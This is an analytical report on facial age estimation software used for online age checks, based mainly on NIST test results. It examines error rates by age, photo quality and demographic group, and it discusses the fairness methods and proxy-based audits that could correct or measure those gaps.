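The perfect estimator delays 13.0% of these adults because of the buffer. Seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 are below the threshold of 25. Regula's figures are almost the same, so a better algorithm could hardly reduce them at a fixed threshold, but it might let the service lower the threshold safely.

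An inconvenience figure well below the one in the last column is a warning sign. At a threshold of 25, the algorithm from Viante.AI delays only 3.6% of adults because it estimates many people in their early twenties to be 25 or older. It makes the same error with minors, which gives it an ineffectiveness of 12.8%.

The equal weights also make the buffer's burden on adults look small. If a service's adult users were spread evenly from 18 to 30, a perfect estimator with a threshold of 25 would send 54% of them for further proof.

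For the imaginary service with a million accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, Regula's figures imply that raising the threshold from 22 to 25 would catch 1,800 more minors and delay 51,300 more adults, or about 29 adults for each extra minor. Raising it again to 28 would delay another 57,600 adults and catch only about 200 more minors. By these figures, the second increase makes sense only for a company that considers missing a minor more than 200 times as bad as asking an adult for proof.

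### A problem with the published weights

That conclusion depends on p_i, about which the NIST report is inconsistent. Hanaoka and colleagues write that older teenagers are more likely to try, and give an example in which 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds would. But their printed formula for p_i gives the youngest children the most weight.

The published results appear to follow the formula. With the threshold at 25, Regula's algorithm passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds, 0.4% of 15-year-olds, 1.2% of 16-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds. Weighting these rates as the text describes gives an ineffectiveness of 1.9%. The published figure is 0.3%, which requires giving 14-year-olds about 64% of the weight and 17-year-olds about 3%. The published figures for Cognitec, Viante and Yoti's newest algorithm also fit these reversed weights.

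With the weights as described, raising Regula's threshold from 25 to 28 would catch about 1,400 more minors on the imaginary service and delay about 40 more adults for each additional minor caught. A company that considers missing a minor 100 times as bad as delaying an adult should then raise its threshold to 28, whereas under the published figures it should stay at 25.

Hanaoka and colleagues call their model ad hoc and want analysts to replace the weights with local data. Anyone who uses the results should either do that or use the rates for single ages, which don't depend on the weights.

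### How the error grows near the limit

A 14-year-old passes a threshold of 25 only if the software overestimates her age by about 11 years. For a 17-year-old, an overestimate of about eight years is enough, and errors of that size are much more common. The table gives the missed-minor rates for four algorithms at this threshold and the caps New York's attorney general has proposed.

| | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 |
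|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (idemia-002) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Regula (regula-000) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Yoti (yoti-003) | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Jumio (jumio-000) | 3.7% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 11.5% |
| New York's proposed cap | 2% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Of the 33 algorithms, 14 stay within all four caps on these photographs. The other 19 all exceed the cap for 15-year-olds, but only seven of them exceed the cap for 17-year-olds. The proposed caps are therefore strictest for younger teenagers, even though 17-year-olds are the hardest to detect. Jumio's algorithm would meet all four caps with a threshold of 28, but its inconvenience rate would rise from 8.9% to 14.9%.

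The steep rise with age also makes a single missed-minor rate easy to manipulate. Regula's algorithm missed 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds, so a vendor could advertise the lower rate by testing it only on 14-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues recommend testing a working system on the mix of ages it will be used on.

### Photo quality, glasses and looking old for one's age

At border crossings, officers photograph travellers with a webcam and have little time to do it. Heads are often turned, bright backgrounds leave faces dark, and the images are small, with an average of 38 pixels between the eyes. Most algorithms do worse on these photographs than on application photographs, and some do much worse. Among boys aged 14 to 17, Cognitec's algorithm passed 0.5% in the application photographs and 5.1% in the border photographs. The rate rose from 0.5% to 1.3% for the newest algorithm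 from the Slovak company Innovatrics, and from 0.8% to 7.7% for Yoti's newest.

A company choosing software for selfies taken in a dim bedroom would learn more from the border results than from the application results, although neither collection closely resembles selfies. The border results do not show which image defect reduces accuracy, because NIST has not separated the effects of sharpness, exposure and head angle. It has started to examine resolution, and the January 2026 edition added results by the number of pixels between the eyes, according to *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update.

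The software could reject a bad photograph, but nearly all the algorithms returned an age for more than 99% of the border photographs. The main exception was Jumio's, which returned no age for 4.3% of those of people aged 18 to 24. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that a neural network will process any grid of pixels, whatever the image shows. A service that wants to reject poor photographs will usually have to add its own quality check.

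NIST measured the effect of glasses by comparing 16,677 pairs of border photographs of 9,181 people aged 14 to 36. Each pair showed the same person with and without glasses. Glasses raised some algorithms' age estimates and lowered others'. An algorithm from the German company Dermalog overestimated the ages of both men and women more when they wore glasses, while an early Yoti algorithm did so only for women. One from the US company ROC overestimated ages more when people weren't wearing glasses. No single correction would work for every product, but a service can ask users to take their glasses off.

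Some errors stay with a person from one photograph to the next. The artist Noah Kalina has taken a self-portrait every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way each time, and NIST bought 1,991 of them. Estimates for consecutive days differed by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm, but all six algorithms in the first edition overestimated his age, typically by about five years. In the August 2025 edition, every algorithm had an MAE of at least 3 years on his pictures.

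Kalina's case supports the earlier suspicion that age detectors from different companies make errors on the same people, but he is only one man, and he was an adult in all the photographs.

A second photograph of the person, taken at a known age, can reduce this kind of error. NIST lets developers submit a version of their software that uses such a photograph, and Hanaoka reports that doing so cut the MAE of an Idemia algorithm from 3.0 years to 2.0. But few services have one, and those that do may already know the user's age. Hanaoka and colleagues see more use for the method in passport renewal, where it could reveal that someone has sent in an old picture.

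### Software that answers only yes or no

A service with one age limit doesn't need an exact age. In principle, a network trained only to decide whether someone is over 25 could do so more accurately than a general age estimator. NIST therefore also let developers submit a function that returns yes or no. These functions did no better than comparing an estimated age with the threshold.

This is weak evidence against dedicated classifiers, because almost no developers seem to have built one. Five of the six developers in the first edition ran their own age estimator and compared the result with the threshold. The sixth, Unissey, appeared to do better only because its function required an estimate above 25, while the others also accepted exactly 25. Its estimates were whole numbers, so its threshold was effectively 26.

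NIST has since changed the rules to make the test fairer. According to Hanaoka, the yes-or-no function is now optional, and developers should submit one only if it does something more sophisticated than apply a threshold. The function must also return a score instead of a yes or no, for a short list of ages such as 13, 16, 18, 21 and 25.

### The leading figures in 2026

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers the May 2026 edition. A new algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest missed-minor rate at a threshold of 25, at 1.7% (±1.0 percentage point). The article does not specify which ages this figure covers. If it refers to 17-year-olds, the best rate has barely changed since August 2025, when Idemia's was 1.9%.

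Individual companies can improve much faster than the best score does. In the August 2025 edition, Dermalog's previous algorithm passed 15.2% of 17-year-olds. A test result is a poor guide to a company's later products, and a service that bought an older version benefits from the improvement only if it updates.

No algorithm is yet best for every purpose. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, September 2026) reported that rankings shift with the threshold, image resolution, demographics and the weight given to each age. For example, when Regula entered NIST's test in 2025, it came second on missed minors at a threshold of 25 and third on average error among 13- to 16-year-olds, behind two algorithms from Yoti, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*.

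### What stored photographs leave out

The people in these photographs were applying for a visa, crossing a border or under arrest. They had little reason to try to look older, and an official controlled the camera. A 16-year-old trying to get past an age check holds the camera and can choose the angle and the light. NIST did not test disguises or cosmetics, which a later section covers, so real missed-minor rates may be higher than its figures.

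The test also leaves out repeated attempts. NIST does measure how much age estimates vary within half-minute videos of 482 people sitting almost still. This gives some idea of the random error, but it doesn't show how many minors would pass on a second or third try, a figure needed for the earlier calculations.

Besides the estimator, a working age check needs a way to tell a live face from a photograph held up to the camera, and a fallback for people who fail. Hanaoka puts both outside the test's scope. The tested algorithms are prototypes and may differ from what vendors sell. NIST does not certify them or set a minimum accuracy, so a high ranking does not guarantee that a vendor's product is good enough for a particular rule.

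### Limits at 13 and 16

A buffer works tolerably for a limit of 18 because most of the adults it delays can show a document, but many teenagers can't. With a limit of 13 and the same seven-year buffer, the threshold would be 20, so every teenager would need further proof even if the age estimates were perfect. Without a buffer, someone who has just turned 13 has about an even chance of being refused, even if the software is as likely to overestimate ages as to underestimate them.

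According to the August 2025 results, a service with an age limit of 16 would need a threshold of 20 with Idemia's newest algorithm, or 23 with Yoti's, to pass no more than 5% of 15-year-olds. To pass no more than 1%, it would need thresholds of 23 and 27. Even at a threshold of 20, most 16- to 19-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way, which is a serious difficulty for a law like Australia's social media ban.

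Hanaoka and colleagues warn that a buffer that works at 18 is only roughly valid at lower ages. Regula's algorithm passes 2.4% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25 and 3.1% of 20-year-olds at a threshold of 28, although the gap is eight years both times. The application photographs include nobody under 14, so they can't be used to test a buffer at 13.

For younger children, the August 2025 edition relies on the visa photographs, all from Mexico. In these pictures, software estimates children's ages more closely than adults'. The best algorithm in the first edition was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Accuracy may differ for children from other countries, and in April 2025 Hanaoka announced a global collection that would start at age 0.

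Spaces reserved for teenagers are even harder to police, because they have to keep out adults as well as younger children. A chat room for 13- to 16-year-olds needs two age thresholds, so an estimate that is too high or too low can exclude someone who belongs there. NIST tests this case separately. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in October 2024 Yoti's algorithm had the lowest average error for this age group, at 1.88 years. It correctly placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the group, and it wrongly accepted 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12.

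These errors are large because the group spans only four years. Narrowing the accepted range would keep out more 12-year-olds and adults, but it would also turn away more of the teenagers the room is for. An algorithm can also be better at one end of the range than the other. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark Shufti makes debut* reports that in the February 2026 edition, ROC's algorithm ranked 15th at keeping out 8- to 12-year-olds and 25th at keeping out people aged 17 to 22.

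## How error rates differ between groups of people

Age estimators fail far more often for some groups than for others. With the threshold at 25, an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted to NIST in early 2025 passed 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Regula's algorithm, one of the strongest in the August 2025 edition, passed 7% of the girls and none of the boys. A service with an age limit of 18 that used either algorithm would therefore protect these boys much better than these girls.

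### Missed minors by sex and region of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues divide the people in the application photographs into 12 groups, by sex and six regions of birth. For five of these groups, the table gives the share of 17-year-olds that six of the 33 algorithms passed at a threshold of 25.

| | East African girls | West African girls | East European girls | West African boys | East European boys |
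|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (idemia-002) | 3% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Regula (regula-000) | 7% | 9% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Yoti (yoti-003) | 11% | 14% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Innovatrics (innovatrics-000) | 20% | 22% | 1% | 7% | 0% |
| Dermalog (dermalog-001) | 13% | 7% | 31% | 9% | 4% |
| Neurotechnology (neurotechnology-000) | 39% | 64% | 12% | 84% | 6% |

West African girls had the highest error rate of the 12 groups with 25 of the 33 algorithms, and East African girls did with three others. East European boys usually had the lowest. But a company can't assume that the product it buys follows this pattern. Dermalog's algorithm did worst on East European girls, and an early algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology did worst on West African boys.

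In 2014, NIST found that software estimated men's ages more accurately than women's, and that it tended to underestimate the ages of Asians and overestimate those of South Americans.

Average errors understate the gaps between groups. In the results that Hanaoka presented in April 2025, the MAE for people aged 14 to 30 ranged from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women, less than a twofold difference. But the errors of about eight years that let a 17-year-old pass can be many times more common in one group than in another.

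Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance, because the groups are fairly small, ranging from 316 photographs of West African boys aged 17 to 1,563 of East Asian boys. Hanaoka and colleagues measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples from each group's photographs, allowing repeats, recalculated the rate each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Innovatrics's rate for East African girls is 20%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. Yoti's rates for the two groups of African girls are 11% and 14%, each plus or minus 3 or 4 points, so the true rates could easily be equal.

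Bootstrapping doesn't work when the software passes nobody, because every new sample also contains nobody who passed. The published interval is then 0%, plus or minus 0. By a common rule of thumb, if none of n people passes, the true rate could be as high as 3/n. With at least 316 East European boys, that upper limit is just under 1%. Regula's rate for East African girls is 7%, plus or minus 2 points, so chance is still a very unlikely explanation for the gap between the two groups.

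### Skin tone or region of birth

The best-known early measurements of error rates by skin tone come from tests of software that classifies people's sex. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If a women-only app like Giggle had used the worst product, it would have turned away about a third of darker-skinned women.

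In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies in the first study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. More recent figures are scarce. The report by Hanaoka and colleagues lists one NIST face evaluation on sex classification, from 2015, and none on race classification.

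*Gender Shades* sorted people by the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale. Hanaoka and colleagues rejected this scale for their own tests because it was designed to describe how easily skin burns and does not measure pigmentation accurately. The same person can also look darker in one photograph than in another, depending on the lighting and the camera. Their main objection is that a neural network can use many features besides skin tone, such as cheekbones, eyebrows and lips. They point to face recognition, where many algorithms produce more false matches for people born in West Africa and China, independently of skin tone.

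Grouping people by region of birth also has weaknesses. It puts Nigeria's Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo in one group, together with people from seven other countries. NIST also leaves out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the UK, France and the US, because being born there is a poor guide to ethnicity. A British company therefore can't use NIST's results to find the error rate for its Black British users, many of whom were born in the UK.

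Whether a study finds a difference in error rates can depend on how it groups people. The final report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial found no significant evidence of systematic differences in error rates between skin tone groups. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trials statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, the Guardian examined the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or South-East Asian background. Both findings could be correct, because a skin tone group can include people from several backgrounds, and the group's average can hide a high error rate for one of them.

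### Whether the gaps are narrowing

To summarize the differences in one number, NIST uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For M groups with error rates x₁ to x_M and an average rate of μ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × M × (M − 1) × μ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. Because the formula divides by the average, only the relative sizes of the rates matter. Two groups with rates of 2% and 4% have a coefficient of 0.33, and so do two groups with rates of 20% and 40%.

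Very poor software can therefore have a low Gini. For 17-year-olds, the algorithm from the Chinese company Hangzhuo AIlu has the lowest of the 33 values, 0.13, but is the least accurate. It passed 34% of East Asian boys, its best group, and 68% of South Asian boys, its worst. Regula's Gini is 0.59, even though it passed no more than 9% of any group. A regulator that ranked products by Gini alone would prefer Hangzhuo AIlu's to Regula's, although it protects every group less.

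Whether newer algorithms are fairer also depends on the measure. By August 2025, the results covered more than one algorithm from each of 11 developers. Between each developer's oldest and newest algorithms, the gap between the highest and lowest rates for 17-year-olds narrowed for eight, barely changed for Dermalog and Innovatrics, and widened from 11 percentage points to 16 for the US company Incode. But the Gini rose for eight developers, stayed the same for two and fell only for Neurotechnology. Most developers had reduced their errors overall, but by a larger proportion in the groups that already had few. The gap in percentage points matters more to a parent worried about how likely her daughter is to get through. Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

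Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that both average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms. Innovatrics had cut its MAE to below 3.5 years for East Africans of both sexes, and Cognitec had reduced its MAE for East African women. Progress still differs by group. In February, Biometric Update reported that ROC's new algorithm had the lowest MAE of any algorithm for South Asian women, at 2.5 years, and for West Africans, but ranked lower for East Asians. These figures are average errors and don't measure how often the algorithms miss minors. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on Innovatrics' latest algorithm, still uses the same six regions and the Gini.

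### One threshold, unequal effects

If a service uses the same threshold for everyone, how well the rule protects minors and how often it delays adults can differ between groups. Suppose a group's age estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true age, with a standard deviation of 4 years. The table compares this group with three others at a threshold of 25. All the inputs are invented.

| Errors in the group | 17-year-olds who pass | 30-year-olds sent for further proof |
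|---|---|---|
| Correct on average | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| Two years too high on average | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Two years too low on average | 0.6% | 22.7% |
| Correct on average, but with a standard deviation of 5 years | 5.5% | 15.9% |

If the software overestimates a group's ages, it misses more of the group's minors and delays fewer of its adults. Underestimating ages has the opposite effect. If the estimates are more scattered, both errors become more common.

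In tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, an algorithm from the Portuguese company Youverse passed only 4% of East Asian 17-year-old girls. But 48% of East Asian women aged 30 would have had to prove that they were over 18, compared with 6% of East European men of the same age. Even at 34, a quarter of East Asian women would have needed proof.

The algorithm wrongly passed 24% of West African 17-year-old girls, compared with 13% of East European girls of the same age. It also wrongly stopped 24% of West African 30-year-old women, compared with 7% of their East European peers. No change to the threshold would reduce both error rates for West Africans.

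Overestimating age does a different kind of harm when children are entitled to special protection. The UK government plans to use facial age estimation in asylum cases, where a child misclassified as an adult could lose the support given to children. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained a leaked Home Office report from April 2025 on seven algorithms tested with 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. The report found bias against people from Sub-Saharan Africa. In JURIST's *Rights group warns against UK facial age estimation plans for asylum process* (2026), Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove says children seeking asylum should not be test subjects for the technology.

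The existing procedure, which does not use face estimation, also makes serious errors. It wrongly identified 755 children as adults in 2025, according to Home Office figures cited in Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. To find out whether software would do better, the Home Office would need to compare both methods on the same people and break down the errors by region of origin.

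### Indian identity photographs

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (September 2026) examines a mostly South Asian population in much more detail than NIST does. In it, Athar, Koner and colleagues describe SwinAge, an age estimator for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, which covers about 1.5 billion people. They trained SwinAge on 1.45 million enrolment photographs and tested it on 283,515 photographs of 192,096 other people.

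The mean absolute error was 2.94 years overall, 2.79 for males and 3.10 for females. The difference between the sexes was largest from ages 15 to 20, close to the age limit in most online rules. The error varied much more with age than with sex. It was 0.75 years for children up to 5 and about 4 years for people over 45.

Aadhaar has age limits at 5, 18 and 60 because small children can enrol without fingerprints, adults can vote and older people can claim pensions. With no buffer at 18, SwinAge misclassified 5.7% of minors as adults and 2.4% of adults as minors. The 5.7% covers minors of every age, including babies, so it isn't directly comparable with NIST's higher rates for 17-year-olds.

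With the age threshold set at 60, SwinAge misjudged 21.4% of people aged 60 or over as too young. It underestimated the ages of people over 60 by about two years on average, partly because the photographs include nobody over 75. If the programme relied on the software alone, it would wrongly deny pensions to more than a fifth of the people old enough to receive them.

SwinAge avoids this by using its age estimate only for triage. It compares the estimate with the birth date the applicant declared. If the two fall on opposite sides of an age limit and the estimate is far enough from the limit, a human operator reviews the case. The applicant can contest the flag, and the enrolment goes ahead in the meantime. For the age limit of 18, ignoring estimates within 1.8 years of it reduces the two error rates to 2.2% and 0.8%.

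Operators' workload depends heavily on how large a discrepancy triggers a review. A threshold of at least 10 years between the estimated and declared ages would flag 1.5% of the test photographs, while a threshold of 5 years would flag 19.5%. A group with less accurate estimates would still face more reviews, but a review harms an applicant much less than a refusal does.

The study measures errors against declared ages, which the software is meant to check. If a 16-year-old registered as 18 and SwinAge estimates her age as 16, the test counts the correct estimate as an error. If false declarations are more common in one group, they will also distort comparisons between groups. Athar and colleagues recommend comparing how often the software sends members of each group for review, because a gap of 0.3 years in average error doesn't show how much harm the gap does. Their own breakdown by sex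 covers only average error.

### Why the errors differ

The most common explanation is that developers train their software on too few faces from some groups. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) focuses on gaps in the data used to train and test software that estimates age from faces. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the study identifies the shortage of high-quality, representative data as the main barrier to accuracy and fairness, and concludes that the market alone is unlikely to fix the shortage.

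Changes between versions of the same product support this explanation. Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84% of 17-year-old West African boys. The next one, submitted nine months later, passed 10%, while the rate for East Asian boys went from 36% to 37%. West African boys' appearance had not changed in that time, so the earlier errors must have come from the software. New training data is a likely reason for the improvement, but the company may have changed something else.

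More balanced data may shrink a gap without closing it. Athar and colleagues also tested SwinAge on a public collection of police photographs, 85% of them of men, after training it further on part of the collection. The MAE was 2.05 years for men and 2.74 for women, a gap of 0.7 years. In the Indian photographs, where the numbers of males and females are nearly equal, the gap was 0.3 years. The two collections differ in other ways, so the balance between the sexes may not fully explain the smaller gap.

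Too little training data could also explain why some groups suffer both errors. When a face gives the software few clues, the safest guess is close to the average age in the training data, so the software overestimates young people's ages and underestimates older people's. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem* calls this a bias to the mean. NIST's results for Cognitec's algorithm fit this explanation. West African women had the most overestimated ages of any group up to age 21, and the most underestimated ages at most points from the late thirties to 45.

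Poor image quality can make the differences much larger. Youverse's algorithm passed 12% of 17-year-old East African boys in the application photographs and 83% in the border photographs. For East Asian girls, the rate rose only from 4% to 8%. Underexposure in the border photographs may hide more detail in darker skin, but NIST has not tested this. A company that looked only at the application photographs would conclude that West African girls were the least protected group and miss a much bigger problem with East African boys.

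Some people also look older than they are. On a public set of photographs, SwinAge's mean absolute error fell from 4.75 years to 4.22 when Athar and colleagues scored it against how old the people looked instead of their true ages. Sun, illness and hardship can affect how old someone looks. Biometric Update reports that critics of the UK's asylum plans argue that normal expectations about ageing may not hold for people who have lived through extreme circumstances. More training photographs would help if everyone in a group looked about three years older than the software expected, but they would help much less if hardship had aged only some of them.

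Make-up may explain part of the higher rates among girls, since models can treat lipstick as a sign of adulthood, according to Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE*. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Innovatrics' algorithm passed 1% of East European girls and 20% of East African girls, and make-up habits would have to differ enormously between the regions to account for that gap. Neurotechnology's first algorithm also passed more African boys than African girls. Training data and image quality are better-supported explanations, because the errors change so much when the software or the camera changes.

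### Disabled and transgender people

Almost no evidence exists on error rates for transgender people. The test photographs in the Indian study included only 26 transgender people, too few for Athar and colleagues to report an error rate. NIST's breakdown has only two categories, male and female.

Transgender adults may also find it harder to correct a wrong estimate, because the name, sex or photograph on their identity document may not match their current appearance. Tech Policy Press' *Age verification is locking trans people out of the internet* notes that many of the US states passing age verification laws are also restricting transgender students' access to bathrooms and sports. Some adults in those states may be unwilling to give a website a document that reveals they are transgender.

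*The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, an article in a disability newsletter, argues that nobody has measured how often age estimation fails for disabled people's faces as rigorously as researchers have for other groups. It recommends labelling disability in training data and measuring the differences in accuracy.

Measuring error rates for disabled people would be difficult, because disabilities affect faces in many different ways. Facial paralysis and Down's syndrome, for example, could push age estimates in different directions, so the average error over all disabled people might be small even if the errors for each condition are large. Measuring a missed-minor rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 450 people. A tester would need that many 17-year-olds with each condition and would have to collect sensitive medical information about all of them.

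## Correcting for race or sex when these too must be guessed

If an age estimator overestimates one group's ages by two years, a service could set that group's threshold two years higher. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) developed the general method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It leaves the detector unchanged and sets a threshold for each group so that the error rates match. The service must know each person's group when it makes the decision, but a selfie doesn't include a record of the person's race or sex. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) handles this case by first training a model to predict the group. The correction then relies on a second detector that also makes errors.

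The service could ask users for their race or sex instead of guessing it, but a 16-year-old who learns which answer gets the lower threshold will probably give that answer.

### What a separate threshold can fix

The table uses two of the invented groups from the previous section. Age estimates are correct on average for Group X and two years too high for Group Y.

| Thresholds | 17-year-olds who pass, X | 17-year-olds who pass, Y | 30-year-olds delayed, X | 30-year-olds delayed, Y |
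|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for everyone | 2.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| 25 for X and 27 for Y, groups known | 2.3% | 2.3% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 25 for X and 27 for Y, 20% of each group mislabelled | 1.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| 27 for everyone | 0.6% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 10.6% |

Separate thresholds cut the gap in missed minors from 4.4 percentage points to 1.2, even when one label in five is wrong. A single threshold of 27 would protect Group Y's minors even better and needs no labels, but it would delay more than twice as many of Group X's 30-year-olds as a threshold of 25 does.

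The third row assumes that mislabelling is unrelated to how old someone looks. Suppose instead that every 17-year-old in Group Y who would pass at 25 is among those mislabelled as Group X. They would all face the lower threshold and pass, so Group Y's rate would stay at 6.7%.

Separate thresholds also work poorly when a group's estimates are more scattered. With a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 4, a threshold of 27 lowers the missed-minor rate to 2.3% but delays 27% of 30-year-olds. Hardt and colleagues use the term equalized odds for matching both error rates across groups. Meeting this standard can require deciding some cases at random, which makes the system less accurate for the group it serves best. They see an advantage in this because a weak detector then hurts the company, which gives it a reason to improve the detector, but the company could also settle for the worse performance.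 *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an audit without separate figures for each subgroup can record a gain in fairness that came from making the model worse for everyone.

### Objections to acting on a guessed race or sex

Two women are both 23, and a service estimates that both are 26. Under the separate thresholds above, the one labelled Group Y must show a passport, while the other gets in without one. If the groups are races, the service has treated the woman labelled Group Y worse because of a guess about her race.

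US regulators can use inferred race to check lenders for discrimination, but nobody may use it to decide who gets a loan, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018). Credit law doesn't settle whether an age check could use thresholds based on race, but a company that tried it would invite the same objection, that it was using race to decide how to treat individuals. In Europe, an inferred race may also count as personal data that requires consent.

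The main reply is that a single threshold also treats the groups unequally, because it leaves one group's children less protected. Equal thresholds and equal protection are both reasonable ideas of fairness, but a service can't provide both while its detector makes more errors for one group.

Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that every prediction of a person's gender is illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. A wrong guess misgenders someone, and even a correct one treats gender as something an outsider can read from a face or a name. Most systems also have no category for nonbinary people.

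Dong and Wang nevertheless defend guessing gender to measure discrimination across a whole population. Discrimination often depends on how others perceive someone, so a guess about perceived gender can be the right measure even when it doesn't match the person's identity. An interviewer biased against women, for example, reacts to whether he thinks the applicant is a woman. Ruling out all such guesses would also help companies that don't want anyone to check them. Dong and Wang would allow the practice only where it brings a real benefit and no reasonable alternative exists, and they say it can't properly measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people.

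This defence could cover an audit of an age estimator, but not a threshold that depends on guessed sex, because the threshold is applied to individuals. The estimator also responds to how a face looks, so perceived sex may explain its errors better than identity does.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The best-known method of guessing race for audits is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census figures on the racial mix of people with a given surname and on where people of each race live:

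P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / Σ P(race′ | surname) × P(area | race′), summed over all races

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. If a neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all White Americans, someone with that surname who lives there has an 80% chance of being Black.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This is false wherever relatives with the same name live near each other. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race to test a version that also uses first names. Of the people it labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and of those it labelled White, 86.1% were White. However, it labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly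 and labelled 32% of them White.

Results also vary with the version of BISG and the sample. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) applied ordinary BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters, assigning a race whenever its probability exceeded 50%, and found that 47% of the people labelled Black were White. Meta uses the same cut-off when it checks the delivery of housing, job and credit advertisements for racial bias.

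Chen and colleagues note that BISG supported a $98 million fine against a large car-loan company. Republican staff of a US House committee called the regulator's method "junk science". Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since allowed for similar methods in their rules or draft rules on testing for discrimination.

### How wrong labels shrink a measured gap

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an age estimator misses more girls than boys but has to guess each minor's sex. Let m_G and m_B be the true missed-minor rates for girls and boys. Let a be the share of people labelled girls who are girls, and b the share of people labelled boys who are boys. If labelling errors are independent of the outcome within each sex, girls mislabelled as boys pass the age check as often as other girls do, and likewise for boys. The auditor then measures

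rate among labelled girls = a × m_G + (1 − a) × m_B

rate among labelled boys = (1 − b) × m_G + b × m_B

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (m_G − m_B)

If the estimator misses 10% of girls and 2% of boys, the true gap is 8 points. Suppose 80% of the children labeled girls are girls and 80% of those labeled boys are boys, so a and b are both 0.8. The measured rates are then 8.4% and 3.6%, a gap of 4.8 points. If a + b is 1, the labels carry no information about sex and the measured gap is zero.

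The formula uses the share of labels that are correct, which can be much lower than the share of people labelled correctly. Suppose a detector correctly labels 80% of people in each of two groups, but one group is only 10% of the population. Because that group is small, only 31% of the labels assigning people to it are correct, compared with 97% for the larger group. A true 8-point gap between the groups would appear as 2.2 points, so an audit is most likely to overlook harm to small minorities.

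An auditor who knows a and b can divide the measured gap by (a + b − 1) to recover the true one. This also multiplies the random error, so for the small minority, a margin of plus or minus 1 point becomes about plus or minus 3.6 points.

### When the labelling errors depend on the outcome

Independence is a strong assumption, because make-up may make a sex detector more likely to label a girl correctly and may also raise the age estimator's estimate of her age. The table shows 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys, with the same true rates as before. In every case, the detector mislabels 200 of each sex, and the mislabelled boys pass at the usual 2%. The cases differ only in which girls are mislabelled.

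| Girls mislabelled as boys | Rate among labelled girls | Rate among labelled boys | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 200 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 4.8 points |
| 200 who all fail the age check | 10.4% | 1.6% | 8.8 points |
| 200 who include half of the girls who pass | 5.4% | 6.6% | −1.2 points |

The labels are 80% accurate in every row, but the audit can still understate the gap, overstate it or make boys appear to be the less protected sex.

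*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that an auditor usually can't determine the true gap from guessed labels, even with census data to help. In the first row, an auditor who knew only the measured rates and the accuracy of the labels couldn't rule out any true gap between 12 points in one direction and 12 in the other.

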